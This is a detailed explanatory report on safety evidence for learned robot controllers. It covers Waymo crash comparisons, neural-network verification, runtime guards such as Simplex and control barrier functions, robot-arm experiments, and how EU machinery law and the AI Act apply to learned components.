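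The human benchmark comes from police reports and traffic data for the same counties. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The US road safety regulator estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human figure for injuries accordingly. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, rather than 82%.

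Other differences are harder to remove. The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, and it does not adjust for the time of day. A separate insurance study by Swiss Re with Waymo, still under peer review, compared Waymo's claims over 25 million miles with claims for recent car models. Waymo's cars had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims, so newer vehicles probably do not explain most of the benefit.

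Waymo does this analysis itself and has a commercial interest in the result. It uses crash reports required by federal rules, publishes the data for others to check, and has described its methods in peer-reviewed papers. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American campaign group, objects that Waymo's mileage is tiny compared with the 3.2 trillion miles Americans drove in 2023. Waymo replies that statistical confidence depends mainly on the number of crashes in the smaller group and the size of the difference. This is a good answer for injuries, since the difference between 183 crashes and 1,024 is far too large to be chance.

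The objection is stronger for deaths. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to compare fatal crashes separately. By the rule of three, even zero fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles would show only that the rate was below about 1.1 per 100 million miles.

The figures also leave out harm in which nothing touches the Waymo car, such as when it blocks an ambulance or stops suddenly and makes two other vehicles collide. They exclude these cases because police data count human drivers' crashes the same way. The figures also combine many software versions, so a good average reflects earlier releases, and a new release has no record of its own. Waymo says it uses its safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough, and uses the crash data afterwards to check that process.

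The record therefore strongly supports a safety claim about a particular fleet, with its sensors, maintenance and remote assistants, on streets like those where it has driven. It doesn't show how the cars would perform without the assistants or in snow, which these cities rarely get. It cannot support a claim about a picking arm, which has different software and hazards and works within reach of the same person all day. An arm manufacturer could use the same method, but would need data on hours of exposure, which the accident records for industrial robots lack.

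### What a proof about a neural network can cover

Formal verification can prove some properties of a network without millions of trials. The most common proof is of local robustness, which means that no change smaller than a stated size to one particular input, such as a picture, can alter the network's output.

A toy network with one input, x, shows how this works. Its two internal units each output zero if their sum is negative:

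h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, x − 0.2), y = h₁ − h₂

Suppose the arm slows down whenever y is above 0.05, and the sensor reads 0.6 but may be wrong by 0.1. A verification tool has to show that the arm slows for every x from 0.5 to 0.7. Over that range, h₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and h₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. Because the tool doesn't track that h₁ and h₂ rise together, it can establish only that y lies between 0 and 0.4. The proof fails because those bounds allow values below 0.05, even though y is 0.2 for every x in the range.

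If the tool splits the range at 0.6 and repeats the calculation, it finds that y is at least 0.1 in each part, which proves the property for infinitely many inputs. Larger networks need many more splits. Each unit that could be on or off doubles the number of possible cases, so 100 such units allow up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Good tools rule out most of these cases in groups, but the computation needed can still grow quickly.

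Researchers compare tools for verifying neural networks at an annual competition. Eight teams took part in 2025, with 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The 2026 competition, in Lisbon, again aimed to compare how fast the tools are and how large a problem they can handle (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). A tool that succeeds on these problems may still be unable to verify a given robot's network. Paterson and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the methods did not yet scale to the networks in many industrial applications.

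The Toyota controller illustrates the gap. It takes up to six colour images at each of two moments, or about 1.8 million numbers, and produces 320 numbers that describe the next movements. It also runs part of its network several times for each decision, and a proof would have to cover every pass.

Besides size, another obstacle is writing down the requirement to be proved. Engineers can write "the arm never moves while the gate is open" in one line of logic because the program has a variable for the gate. A camera image has no variable for "a forearm is in the bin", so nobody can write the corresponding requirement for every possible picture. Engineers can prove only that the network's answer stays the same near pictures that people have already labelled. In the stop-sign example, a tool called DeepCert adds simulated fog to each test picture and finds how thick it can get before the network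 fails. This is more useful than a proof about arbitrary changes to pixels, but it covers only those pictures and that model of fog.

When engineers cannot prove that a controller meets a requirement, they can use falsification, in which software searches for an input that makes the controller violate it. Manganaris and colleagues note that falsification is effective at finding faults but provides no guarantee when it finds none.

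Some requirements concern only the output, such as a maximum speed. Engineers can enforce these more easily outside the network, with a separate safety function. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international report on AI and functional safety, discusses this kind of function. Toyota's robots already had a conventional layer of this kind, which turned the learned controller's requests into joint movements and handled collision avoidance.

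## Putting a scripted guard around a learned controller

Keeping a robot away from an obstacle is harder than limiting its speed, because a moving robot needs time and distance to stop. When a collision is only a few centimetres away, it may be too late for any command to prevent it. A runtime guard therefore has to predict where an action will lead before the robot carries it out.

Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014), in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, made an early case for checks of this kind. They noted that under ISO/TS 15066, then in preparation, engineers were expected to assess a finished task before the robot went into use, but a robot that learns from demonstrations picks up new tasks later. Part of the safety check might therefore have to take place during operation. One advantage is that the guard then has to check only the behaviour the robot is about to adopt,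 rather than the huge number it could adopt.

### The Simplex arrangement

In a Simplex arrangement, a learned controller normally runs the robot, and a simpler controller that engineers have verified can take over from it. For the bin arm, the simpler controller might do nothing except brake. The system repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. A monitor predicts the range of states the robot could be in after that action, allowing for errors in the sensors and motors.
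3. The monitor checks whether the simpler controller could still bring the robot to a safe state from anywhere in that range.
4. If it could, the robot carries out the action. If not, the simpler controller takes over.

A state is recoverable if the simpler controller can reach a safe state from it without causing harm on the way. The monitor has to switch to the simpler controller while the robot is still in a recoverable state. Suppose a robot approaches a wall at 1 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s², so it needs 0.25 metres to stop. The monitor runs ten times a second, so the robot covers 0.1 metres between checks. At 0.30 metres from the wall, the robot is still recoverable, and a monitor that checks only the current state would let it continue. At the next check it is 0.20 metres away, and even with full braking it hits the wall at about 0.45 m/s. A monitor that predicts one step ahead would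 start braking at 0.30 metres, and the robot would stop 5 centimetres from the wall.

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes this pattern. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the report unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The backup can be another controller or a fail-safe action such as switching off the power.

The safety argument about collisions then depends on the monitor, the switch and the simpler controller. A company could retrain its network every month without repeating it, provided the network cannot interfere with those components. The designers also need a rule for handing control back. If the learned controller regains control immediately and proposes the same action, the robot may stop and start repeatedly in front of the same obstacle.

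One way to carry out the third step is to simulate the simpler controller from the predicted state and check whether the robot comes safely to rest. Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, point out that this avoids working out every recoverable state beforehand. However, the simulation may take too long for a fast control loop, and a learned controller that ignores the limits may trigger the backup so often that the robot gets little done.

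### Control barrier functions and the wall

A control barrier function measures the safety margin as a number, h, which is zero or more when the robot is in a recoverable state. The guard allows an action only if

dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here dh/dt is how fast the margin changes under that action, and γ is a positive number the engineer chooses. When the margin is large, the action may reduce it quickly. As the margin approaches zero, so does the permitted rate of decrease, and h therefore never becomes negative. If the learned controller proposes a forbidden action, the guard typically substitutes the closest permitted one, so it intervenes more gradually than it would by switching to a backup.

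For the robot approaching a wall, let d be the remaining distance, v the speed and b the maximum braking rate. Braking from speed v takes a distance of v²/(2b), so the margin is

h = d − v²/(2b)

This is zero or more as long as

v ≤ √(2bd)

The guard caps the speed at the square root of twice the braking rate times the remaining distance. If the robot has speed v, acceleration a and maximum braking rate b, the margin between the remaining distance and the braking distance changes at a rate of −v − va/b. Under full braking, a equals −b and the rate is zero, because both distances shrink equally fast. Full braking therefore always keeps the robot within the cap, so the guard always has at least one action it can permit.

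For other actions, the condition becomes a ≤ b(γh/v − 1). At 1 m/s and one metre from the wall, with b at 2 m/s², the margin h is 0.75 metres. If γ is 1 per second, the robot must already be slowing at 0.5 m/s² or more. If γ is 2 per second, it may still speed up at up to 1 m/s². The robot can't hit the wall with either setting, so γ only determines how early the guard intervenes.

Real guards also have to allow for delay and sensor error. If the robot travels at speed v for a reaction time τ before braking, and the distance reading may be too long by e, the requirement is

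vτ + v²/(2b) ≤ d − e

and the speed cap becomes

v ≤ √(b²τ² + 2b(d − e)) − bτ

The table uses a braking rate of 2 m/s², a delay of 0.1 seconds and a sensor error of 5 centimetres.

| Measured distance to the wall | Cap without delay or error | Cap with both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 m | 2.00 m/s | 1.76 m/s |
| 0.25 m | 1.00 m/s | 0.72 m/s |
| 0.10 m | 0.63 m/s | 0.29 m/s |
| 0.05 m | 0.45 m/s | 0 |

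Delay and error matter most close to the wall, where they cut the permitted speed by more than half. If the robot could accelerate during the delay, the permitted speed would have to be even lower. If the obstacle is a person, the guard must also subtract the distance the person could cover, as in separation monitoring.

The cap works only if the robot can brake at least as hard as the guard assumes. Suppose a heavy load halves the robot's braking to 1 m/s², but the guard still assumes 2 m/s². One metre from the wall, the simple cap allows 2 m/s, and the robot hits the wall at about 1.4 m/s even though the guard has applied its formula correctly.

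### Finding the recoverable states of a real arm

The wall example has two quantities, distance and speed, but a six-joint arm has twelve, a position and a speed for each joint. Lunardi and colleagues explain that it is generally infeasible to calculate the arm's recoverable states exactly. Engineers can approximate them, often with a neural network, but they then lose the guarantee. Even a set that contains only recoverable states may not be enough, because the arm may have to leave the set to reach safety.

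Lunardi and colleagues tested several motion planners, with 400 attempts each, on a simulated arm that had to reach a point close to a ball and the floor. A planner with no safety condition at the end of its plan failed almost 70% of the time when it planned only 75 milliseconds ahead. A planner that had to end every plan at a standstill never hit an obstacle or a joint limit, but it was less efficient. It scored more than 30% worse than the best possible, compared with about 15 to 18% worse for planners that used a learned estimate of the recoverable states. The most reliable of those planners failed in less than 2% of attempts at its more cautious settings.

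These were planners, not guards around learned controllers, but a guard's designer faces the same choice. A backup that only stops the robot is easy to verify but makes it slow down early. A larger set of recoverable states gives the robot more freedom but is harder to verify. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 also warns that overly simple limits can constrain a learned component so much that it merely imitates the limiter.

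### Two guards tested on robot arms

Two recent experiments used different kinds of intervention on the same model of arm, the Franka FR3. The guard built by Kumar and colleagues steers the arm around obstacles. Before the arm moves, software divides the gripper's possible positions and speeds into cells and computes which cells let the gripper reach its goal without a collision, even under the worst disturbance the designers assumed. During operation, the guard predicts the next short stretch of motion. If that motion could take the gripper outside those collision-free cells, the guard chooses from a precomputed list of safe accelerations, favouring one that stays close to the learned motion.

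In simulation, the arm traced ten handwriting shapes from ten starting points with each of three learning methods, for a total of 300 trials. Of these, 185 had only obstacles, 66 had only pushes to the arm, 32 had both, and 17 had neither. The arm completed 95.67% of the trials and never hit anything. With a guard based on barrier functions, it completed 65.67% and collided in 18%. That guard used settings from an earlier paper, so one tuned for these tasks might have done better. Kumar and colleagues also ran a C-shaped motion on a real arm while people pushed it by hand. The arm recovered and stopped within 10 millimetres of its goal, but the obstacle it avoided existed only in software.

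*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach, with a guard that never changes the arm's path. It protects diffusion policies, which are learned controllers that turn random noise into a short sequence of movements. The guard converts the sequence into a path and slows or stops the arm along it. Before each small step, it checks that the arm could take the step and then stop safely, wherever the person might have moved in the meantime. If the check fails, the arm carries out the last stopping maneuver that passed.

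Staying on the path avoids distribution shift. A barrier-function guard pushes the arm sideways into positions the demonstrations never covered, and the learned controller often cannot recover from there. Römer and colleagues also left speed out of the controller's inputs, so that slowing the arm would not itself produce unfamiliar inputs.

They tested three tasks. In the first, the arm sorted red blocks into a box while a person took the green ones, and the arm had to be still whenever contact was possible. In the second, it took a block from a person's hand, and impact energy was limited to 0.265 joules for a free hand and 0.014 joules for a clamped one. In the third, it put a fork into a mouth, and the limit was 0.001 joules to protect the eyes. The counted feeding runs used a printed face with a hole for the mouth. Each row of the table covers 30 runs with the guard and 30 without. SmolVLA,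 in the third row, is a learned model that also takes instructions in words.

| Task | Success without guard | Success with guard | Time in an unsafe state without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 77% | 80% | 67% | 0% |
| Handover | 100% | 97% | 32% | 0% |
| Handover, SmolVLA | 77% | 80% | 41% | 0% |
| Feeding | 63% | 63% | 85% | 0% |

An unsafe state here means the arm was moving with too much energy for the places the person could have reached, whether or not it hit anyone. Every run without the guard included such a state, even though the controllers often completed the task.

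On the sorting task, a barrier-function guard succeeded in 43% of runs, compared with 80% for the path-keeping guard. With 30 runs each, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It was larger in simulation, where the barrier-function guard succeeded in 4% of runs and the path-keeping guard in roughly 70%.

Adding a guard can still reduce performance indirectly. In the hardest simulated task, the controller succeeded in 74% of runs with its usual motor commands. When Römer and colleagues converted the commands into the form their guard needed, success fell to 34%, even with the guard switched off. A company therefore has to retest the learned controller with its commands in the guard's format.

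An arm that never leaves its path cannot get past a stationary obstacle. If someone leaves a toolbox in the way, the arm will wait until someone removes it, while the guard built by Kumar and colleagues could go around it. Römer and colleagues leave stationary obstacles to future work.

### What the proofs guarantee and what the tests measured

Both papers combine a mathematical proof with test results, and the two support different claims.

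| | Kumar and colleagues | Römer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Proved under the assumptions | The gripper avoids obstacles and reaches its goal | The arm stops, or stays below the energy limit, wherever it could touch a person |
| Main assumptions | The obstacle map is right, disturbances stay within a set limit, and the safety margin covers the tool | The person's speed and the errors in sensing and motion stay within set limits |
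| Outside the proof | Joint limits | Whether the arm finishes the task |
| Measured | No collisions in 300 simulated trials | No unsafe states in 120 real runs |

Kumar and colleagues prove that the gripper reaches its goal, yet 13 of their 300 trials failed, mainly because of timeouts and joint-limit violations. Twelve of the failures involved motions learned by a neural network. The proof is correct for its model, which treats the gripper as a point moving through space and ignores the joints that move it. The simulated arm could do less than this model assumed.

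The version for moving obstacles also assumes that software can recalculate the safe cells while the arm moves. If the software finds no solution, the arm may carry out the learned motion without any guarantee. On the real arm, the software requested an update every 400 milliseconds, during which a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 64 centimetres.

The absence of collisions in testing is weaker evidence than it may appear. Only 217 of the simulated trials included obstacles, so by the rule of three, the collision rate could still be as high as 1.4% in similar trials. The zero reported by Römer and colleagues is limited because they define an unsafe state with the same calculation of reachable positions that the guard uses. It confirms that the guard works as designed, but not that the sensors always located the person's hand within the assumed error.

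If the assumptions hold, neither guard needs millions of trials to support its proof, but trials are needed to find out how often the assumptions fail. At the bin, a team could measure hand positions with a second, more accurate system and count how often the error exceeds the limit. The team would also need to know how often the guard's own sensors, computer and brakes break down, which is what performance levels grade.

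### Hazards the guard does not cover

A guard can respond only to what its sensors detect. If a carton hides a packer's hand from the camera, the guard can calculate a large safety margin while the gripper closes on the fingers. Allowing for a few centimetres of measurement error does not help, because the system has no estimate of the hand's position.

Some harmful actions break no physical limit. For example, a guard that checks speed, force and distance would allow a hospital robot to hand a patient the wrong box of tablets, as long as the robot stayed within all three limits.

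Engineers can sometimes reduce such a mistake to a simple check. A scanner could compare the box's barcode with the prescription, and the gripper could stay closed until they match. This is still a scripted guard, and an engineer can verify it like the gate interlock, but it depends on correct labels and an up-to-date prescription.

Many situations give no simple signal that a scripted guard can check. In the feeding task, the guard limits how hard the fork can hit a face, but it does not detect that the person has started to choke. Recognising choking from video would probably take a learned monitor, and gathering evidence that the monitor works would raise the same data and testing problems as the controller. But the monitor has a narrower job, and a false alarm may only interrupt a meal, so the team can set it to react to weak signs.

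TR 5469 allows monitors that use AI, but says developers should consider how independent the monitor is from the system it checks. If they train both on pictures of bare forearms, both may miss a forearm in a sleeve. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition suggests using different teams, training data and sensors to reduce shared mistakes. It also cautions against relying on a network's own confidence, because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence.

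### When stopping makes the robot fall

Both guards tested on the Franka arm rely on the arm being able to stay still safely, which it can do because its base is fixed. A humanoid has to keep making small corrections to stay upright, and it falls if its power fails mid-step.

Pressing the emergency stop on a standing robot could make it fall and injure someone it was not going to touch. If its ankles go slack while the rest of its body stays rigid, and its centre of mass is one metre above the floor, a lean of 2 degrees would grow to about 23 degrees in one second. A 60-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres releases about 470 joules, nearly 1,800 times the energy limit that Römer and colleagues used for a free hand.

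A safer response is to stop the arms and keep balancing, as WPI-CMU's robot did at the DARPA challenge, or to kneel before the power goes off. Both responses need working motors, a charged battery and a balance controller. If engineers trained that controller from data, the safe state depends on the same kind of component the guard was meant to protect against. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 says the decision to switch must ensure that the robot can still reach a safe state despite its inertia or instability, so a humanoid's guard has to act while the robot still has time to kneel.

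Some falls will happen anyway, as they did in the Valkyrie trials. Keeping people farther from the robot than its height protects them from the fall itself, but also prevents them from working beside it.

ISO is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. When last reported, ISO was aiming to publish it in 2028. Until the standard is published, a manufacturer of these robots has to argue for its own definition of a safe state.

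### Where the guard fits in the standards

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), the catalogue entry for TR 5469, distinguishes AI inside a safety function from conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls, and also covers using AI to design safety functions. The learned monitor that slows the arms on the South Korean motor line belongs to the first group. The gate stop around a learned arm and a guard that engineers wrote entirely as rules belong to the second.

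The report uses a scale of usage levels to illustrate this. Level A1 covers AI that can make decisions within the safety system. At level D, engineers have separated the AI from the safety function well enough that it has no effect on it, and existing functional safety standards apply. Level C covers AI outside the safety function that affects it indirectly, for example by changing how often the function has to act.

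Many guarded robots probably belong at level C. Even with a good guard, the quality of the learned controller matters, because it affects how often the guard has to act. If a guard fails once in every 10,000 times it has to act, and the controller triggers it ten times a day on 250 days a year, the guard fails about once every four years. If the controller triggers it only once a year, the guard fails about once every 10,000 years.

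The report also sorts AI technology into three classes, according to whether existing standards apply to it, apply with additional methods, or do not apply. For the third class, it states that no methods were known to reduce the risk sufficiently when it was published. It notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and that some forbid it. Conventional safety functions around a learned controller are therefore currently much easier to justify than AI inside a safety function.

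TR 5469 is a technical report offering guidance. Its planned successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards institute, lists Part 1 as the requirements and keeps the distinction between AI within a safety function and conventional functions around AI. A parallel DIN notice lists Part 2 as guidance. Part 3 will contain worked examples. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* lists it as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026, so its contents could still change.

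## How the three kinds of control are approved

Standards such as the planned TS 22440 describe what evidence a manufacturer should gather, but they do not specify who must examine it before a robot enters service. In the European Union, the manufacturer usually assesses the machine itself, signs a declaration that the machine meets the legal requirements and attaches the CE marking. No authority has to inspect an ordinary robot cell before it is used.

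### One cell in three versions

Suppose an integrator, a company that builds robot cells from bought parts, sells the gated bin-picking cell in three versions. All three use the same hardware, including the two-channel gate stop. In each, a packer works outside the fence at the end of the conveyor.

The scripted version runs the repaired state machine. In the supervised version, a remote worker clicks on the spot in a picture of the bin where the gripper should take hold, and the robot plans and carries out the movement. In the learned version, a network turns camera images into arm movements.

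| | Scripted | Remote person chooses each grasp | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety claim | The stop works, and the program releases items only above the conveyor | The stop works, and neither a wrong click nor a missing answer can cause a dangerous movement | The stop works, and fixed limits keep every movement the network chooses harmless to people outside the fence |
| Main evidence | Calculation and measurements for the stop, model check of the program | The same evidence for the stop, tests of the link, the timers and deliberately wrong clicks | The same evidence for the stop, tests of the limits, picking trials |
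| Who checks it | The integrator | The integrator | The integrator, as long as the network has no safety function |
| What a software change reopens | The changed rules and every property that depends on them | Tests of the link, and trials of how well people read the new screen | The picking trials, and the tests of the limits if the network's commands take a new form |
| What stays unproven | That the rules suit every item that arrives | That the person notices a torn carton or a leaking bottle | How the network handles items unlike those in its training data |

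The argument for the stop is the same for all three versions and rests on the calculated failure rate, the measured stopping time and the tests of the gate switches. An assessor who accepts it for the script has no reason to reject it for the network, as long as the network's software cannot block or delay the stop.

### The hazards that the stop leaves

The gate stop does nothing for the packer outside if an item flies over the fence. Suppose an item leaves the gripper at speed v, at a height h above the top of the fence. Whatever direction it flies in, the furthest it can travel sideways before it drops below the top of the fence is

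R = (v/g)√(v² + 2gh)

where g is gravitational acceleration. If the arm can release items 2 metres above the floor and the fence is 1.4 metres high, h is 0.6 metres. An item then travels up to 0.81 metres at 2 m/s and up to 0.36 metres at 1 m/s. With the fence half a metre beyond the arm's reach, the faster item could clear it and the slower one could not.

The scripted arm follows a path that the engineer knows. An item could still fall mid-swing if the seal is weak, so the engineer must check where the path runs close to the fence and can move it if necessary. The learned arm might release an item anywhere within its reach. The integrator can add a safety function that caps the arm's speed at 1 m/s whatever the network's output, but a 1.5-metre transfer then takes 1.5 seconds instead of 0.75. The supervised arm plans a new path after every click, so it probably needs the cap as well.

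Workers also still face a hazard when they have to go inside. If, hypothetically, the scripted arm jams ten times a shift and the learned one twice, workers would open the gate 2,000 fewer times with the learned arm in a year of 250 shifts. The learned version could therefore reduce a hazard that is prominent in the accident records.

### What European law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Its Annex I lists the products for which a manufacturer may need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. Robot cells are not on the list, so the integrator can assess all three versions itself.

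Part B of the annex includes logic units for safety functions and devices that detect people, so it covers some of the parts engineers use to build protective stops. Manufacturers can assess these parts without outside help only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission has officially listed, and a product that follows them is presumed to meet the requirements they cover.

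Some of those standards do not exist yet. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), draft minutes from April, confirms that the new cybersecurity requirements may mean involving a notified body where harmonised standards are inadequate. The European standards bodies aimed to publish a cybersecurity standard in October 2026. Until the Commission lists a suitable standard, the logic unit is the part of the cell most likely to need an outside examiner, and it is the same in all three versions.

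Removing the fence raises a separate legal problem. At the same meeting, France pointed out that a draft revision of ISO 12100, the basic standard on machine risk assessment, would allow alternatives where fixed or interlocked guards are impractical. This appears to conflict with the Regulation's requirement for physical barriers. The conflict affects an unfenced arm whether a script or a learned network controls it.

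Products in Part A of the annex always require a notified body. They include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. They also include machines with such a system built in, although for these machines the notified body examines only that system.

The adopted text of the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) gives the reasons in its recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of the law. According to recital 54, these systems depend on data, are opaque, act autonomously and connect to other systems, all of which might make harm more likely and more severe. Recital 55 exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". The state machine clearly fits that description, even if engineers use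 it for the gate stop itself.

The learned picker falls outside Part A for a different reason. Under the Regulation, a safety function has to serve a protective measure. Choosing how to lift a carton is not a protective measure, so the picker has no safety function as long as the fence, the stop and the speed cap provide the protection. If the integrator took down the fence and relied on the network to steer around the packer, the network would have a safety function, like the learned monitor on the South Korean motor line.

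This line makes sense when the conventional safeguards cover every serious hazard, but less so when they don't. An integrator who overlooks flying cartons can put a learned picker on the market without anyone outside the company checking the risk assessment. The same is true of a scripted picker, but a reviewer can at least read its program.

Several general requirements still apply to the learned version. Errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations. If the manufacturer intends the machine's behaviour to evolve after sale, the risk assessment must include the foreseeable hazards. Where relevant, such a machine must also communicate what it will do and why in a way operators can understand. A state machine can display the condition that triggered its next movement, whereas a network that outputs motor commands has no comparable reason to display.

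For the supervised version, the most important of these requirements is that connecting a remote device to the machine must not lead to a hazardous situation. The control system must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to cause one. The integrator therefore has to test what happens when the remote worker clicks on the wrong spot or an intruder takes the worker's place.

### Is a frozen network "self-evolving"?

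The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Most learned components stop learning before the manufacturer installs them, so the term would exclude most of them unless it covers networks that engineers froze after training.

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that a system counts as self-evolving if its behaviour came from an adaptive learning process, even if its parameters never change again. Intertek includes neural networks that classify images, systems built on foundation models, and controllers that learned by trial and error and were then frozen. It refers to expert interpretations without naming any, and it sells AI assurance services, so it would benefit if more products needed assessment.

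The wording partly supports this reading. A frozen network is still data-dependent and opaque, two of the four characteristics in recital 54. Frozen networks also fit two of the Regulation's criteria for adding categories to Part A well: a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risks of new technology.

There is also a good case for a narrower reading, since "self-evolving" most naturally describes something that changes by itself. The rule on risk assessment refers to hazards from an intended evolution of behaviour during the machine's lifecycle, which suggests change after sale. A detector with a frozen network does not evolve in this sense, because it would still give the same answer to the same picture after ten years.

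Recital 55 does not resolve the matter, because its exemption requires a system to be both incapable of learning and programmed only to execute certain functions. A frozen network may meet the first condition, but it seems to fail the second, because nobody programmed it in the way that an engineer programs a gate rule.

The Commission has not yet settled the question. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a status article updated in November 2026, reports that the Commission has released four chapters of its official guide, on cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. The editorial group had not fully agreed on the draft about AI-supported safety functions. Even the finished guide will not be legally binding, so a court could read the term differently.

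The dispute matters most for a frozen monitor that a manufacturer builds into its own machine, as on the motor line. The monitor needs a notified body on the broad reading, but the manufacturer may be able to approve it alone on the narrow one. A learned person detector sold as a separate protective device falls under Part B whether or not it counts as self-evolving. If no harmonised standard covers all the requirements for such a detector, the company selling it needs a notified body anyway.

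A notified body would find it difficult to assess an AI-based safety system. In *Einsatz von KI im Maschinenschutz*, an article in the journal of the German accident insurers, Beckers (2025) considers a rigorous safety proof for AI impossible with classical methods. He points out that the usual functional safety standards also apply to AI-based safety systems, although their methods transfer only in part.

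Beckers recommends using AI for assistance functions in the meantime. An assistance function supports the operator but does not count toward the required risk reduction, so it can only supplement safeguards that are already sufficient. The integrator could add a camera with a learned model that sounds a warning when the packer leans over the fence, but the safety argument would still depend on the fence and the stop. The camera must not create new hazards, such as the packer relying on a warning that may not come.

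### What a change reopens

Anyone who substantially modifies a machine after sale in the course of business takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine and has to assess it again. Under the Regulation, a substantial modification is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or new measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

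The table applies this test to some changes at the bin.

| Change | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The integrator retrains the network every month, as planned, and the existing fence, stop and speed cap still suffice | No |
| The owner doubles the speed in the script and fits a taller fence | Probably not, because the safety control system stays the same |
| The owner doubles the speed in the script and adds a scanner that the safety controller has to read | Yes, if the integrator did not plan for it |
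| The owner replaces the script with a network, takes down the fence and adds scanners | Yes, if the integrator did not plan for it |
| The remote service shows its staff a smaller picture of the bin | Probably not |

Whether a change requires a new legal assessment depends on whether the machine needs new protective measures, not on how much of the old evidence still holds. Monthly retraining weakens the earlier picking trials as evidence but need not trigger a new assessment. Giving remote workers a smaller picture could make them overlook torn cartons, but it has no legal consequence either. A careful integrator therefore needs its own rules for which trials to repeat before each release.

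Planned updates still receive some scrutiny because, according to recital 32, the original risk assessment should address software updates that the manufacturer foresees. The integrator can often describe a script update in advance, such as a new rule for a larger carton, but nobody can predict how a network will behave after it is retrained. For a network, the integrator can only assess limits that hold regardless of the version, such as the gate stop and the speed cap. Stronger limits make it more credible to call monthly retraining a foreseen change.

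A learned component with a safety function is harder to update. A retrained network presumably differs from the one the notified body examined, so the manufacturer would have to return to that body with new evidence. Monthly updates would then be slow and expensive.

The Regulation also makes changes easier to trace. It requires a machine to identify the software it needs to operate safely and to collect evidence of any modification to its software. After an accident, an investigator could use this information to find out which version of the network was running, but not why the network moved the arm as it did.

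Certificates issued under the old directive remain valid until they expire, according to the European Commission. If a certified product must also meet new requirements on AI or cybersecurity, the manufacturer can get a supplementary certificate for those requirements alone. The maker of a conventional logic unit therefore does not have to repeat the entire examination.

### The AI Act and its 2026 amendment

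The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers AI in all kinds of products and sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out operations automatically under rules written by people. The state machine at the bin is therefore outside the Act, even if the arm is dangerous.

Hand-written software can still fall under the Act, because the same recital includes systems that draw inferences from knowledge people have encoded. A planner that works out its own sequence of steps from facts and goals supplied by engineers could therefore count as AI, even though it was not trained on data. The supervised version would fall under the Act if a trained vision model turns a click into a grasp, but not if a fixed geometric formula does.

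Beckers explains that a learned component in a machine is high-risk under the AI Act only if it is a safety component and the product requires third-party assessment under the machinery rules. The learned picker does not meet the second condition, because the integrator can assess the cell without a third party. Whether a frozen monitor built into a machine meets that condition depends on the meaning of "self-evolving", so the dispute over that term also affects the monitor's classification.

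Article 14 of the Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and bring it to a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Under the Act, human supervision supplements a high-risk system's other safeguards and does not replace them. A manufacturer can provide a good display and a stop button without showing how often a tired supervisor would press the button in time.

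The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how these duties apply to machinery. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe. The Omnibus moves machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to products in Section B, so Article 14 no longer applies directly to machinery.

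The Commission must instead write the requirements for high-risk AI into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers the legislators gave it. These should apply by 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a summary of the change, lists what the delegated acts must carry over, including the section of the Act that contains Article 14 and the articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. EUROGIP describes the aim as reorganising the obligations without removing them, but adds that the result will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

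This leaves a gap of more than 18 months. From January 2027, a manufacturer whose self-evolving network ensures a safety function will need a notified body, but the Machinery Regulation may not yet contain the AI Act's requirements, such as those on training data and human oversight. The general safety requirements apply in full during that time. Until equivalent standards exist for machinery, manufacturers may also rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act, once the Commission has listed them.

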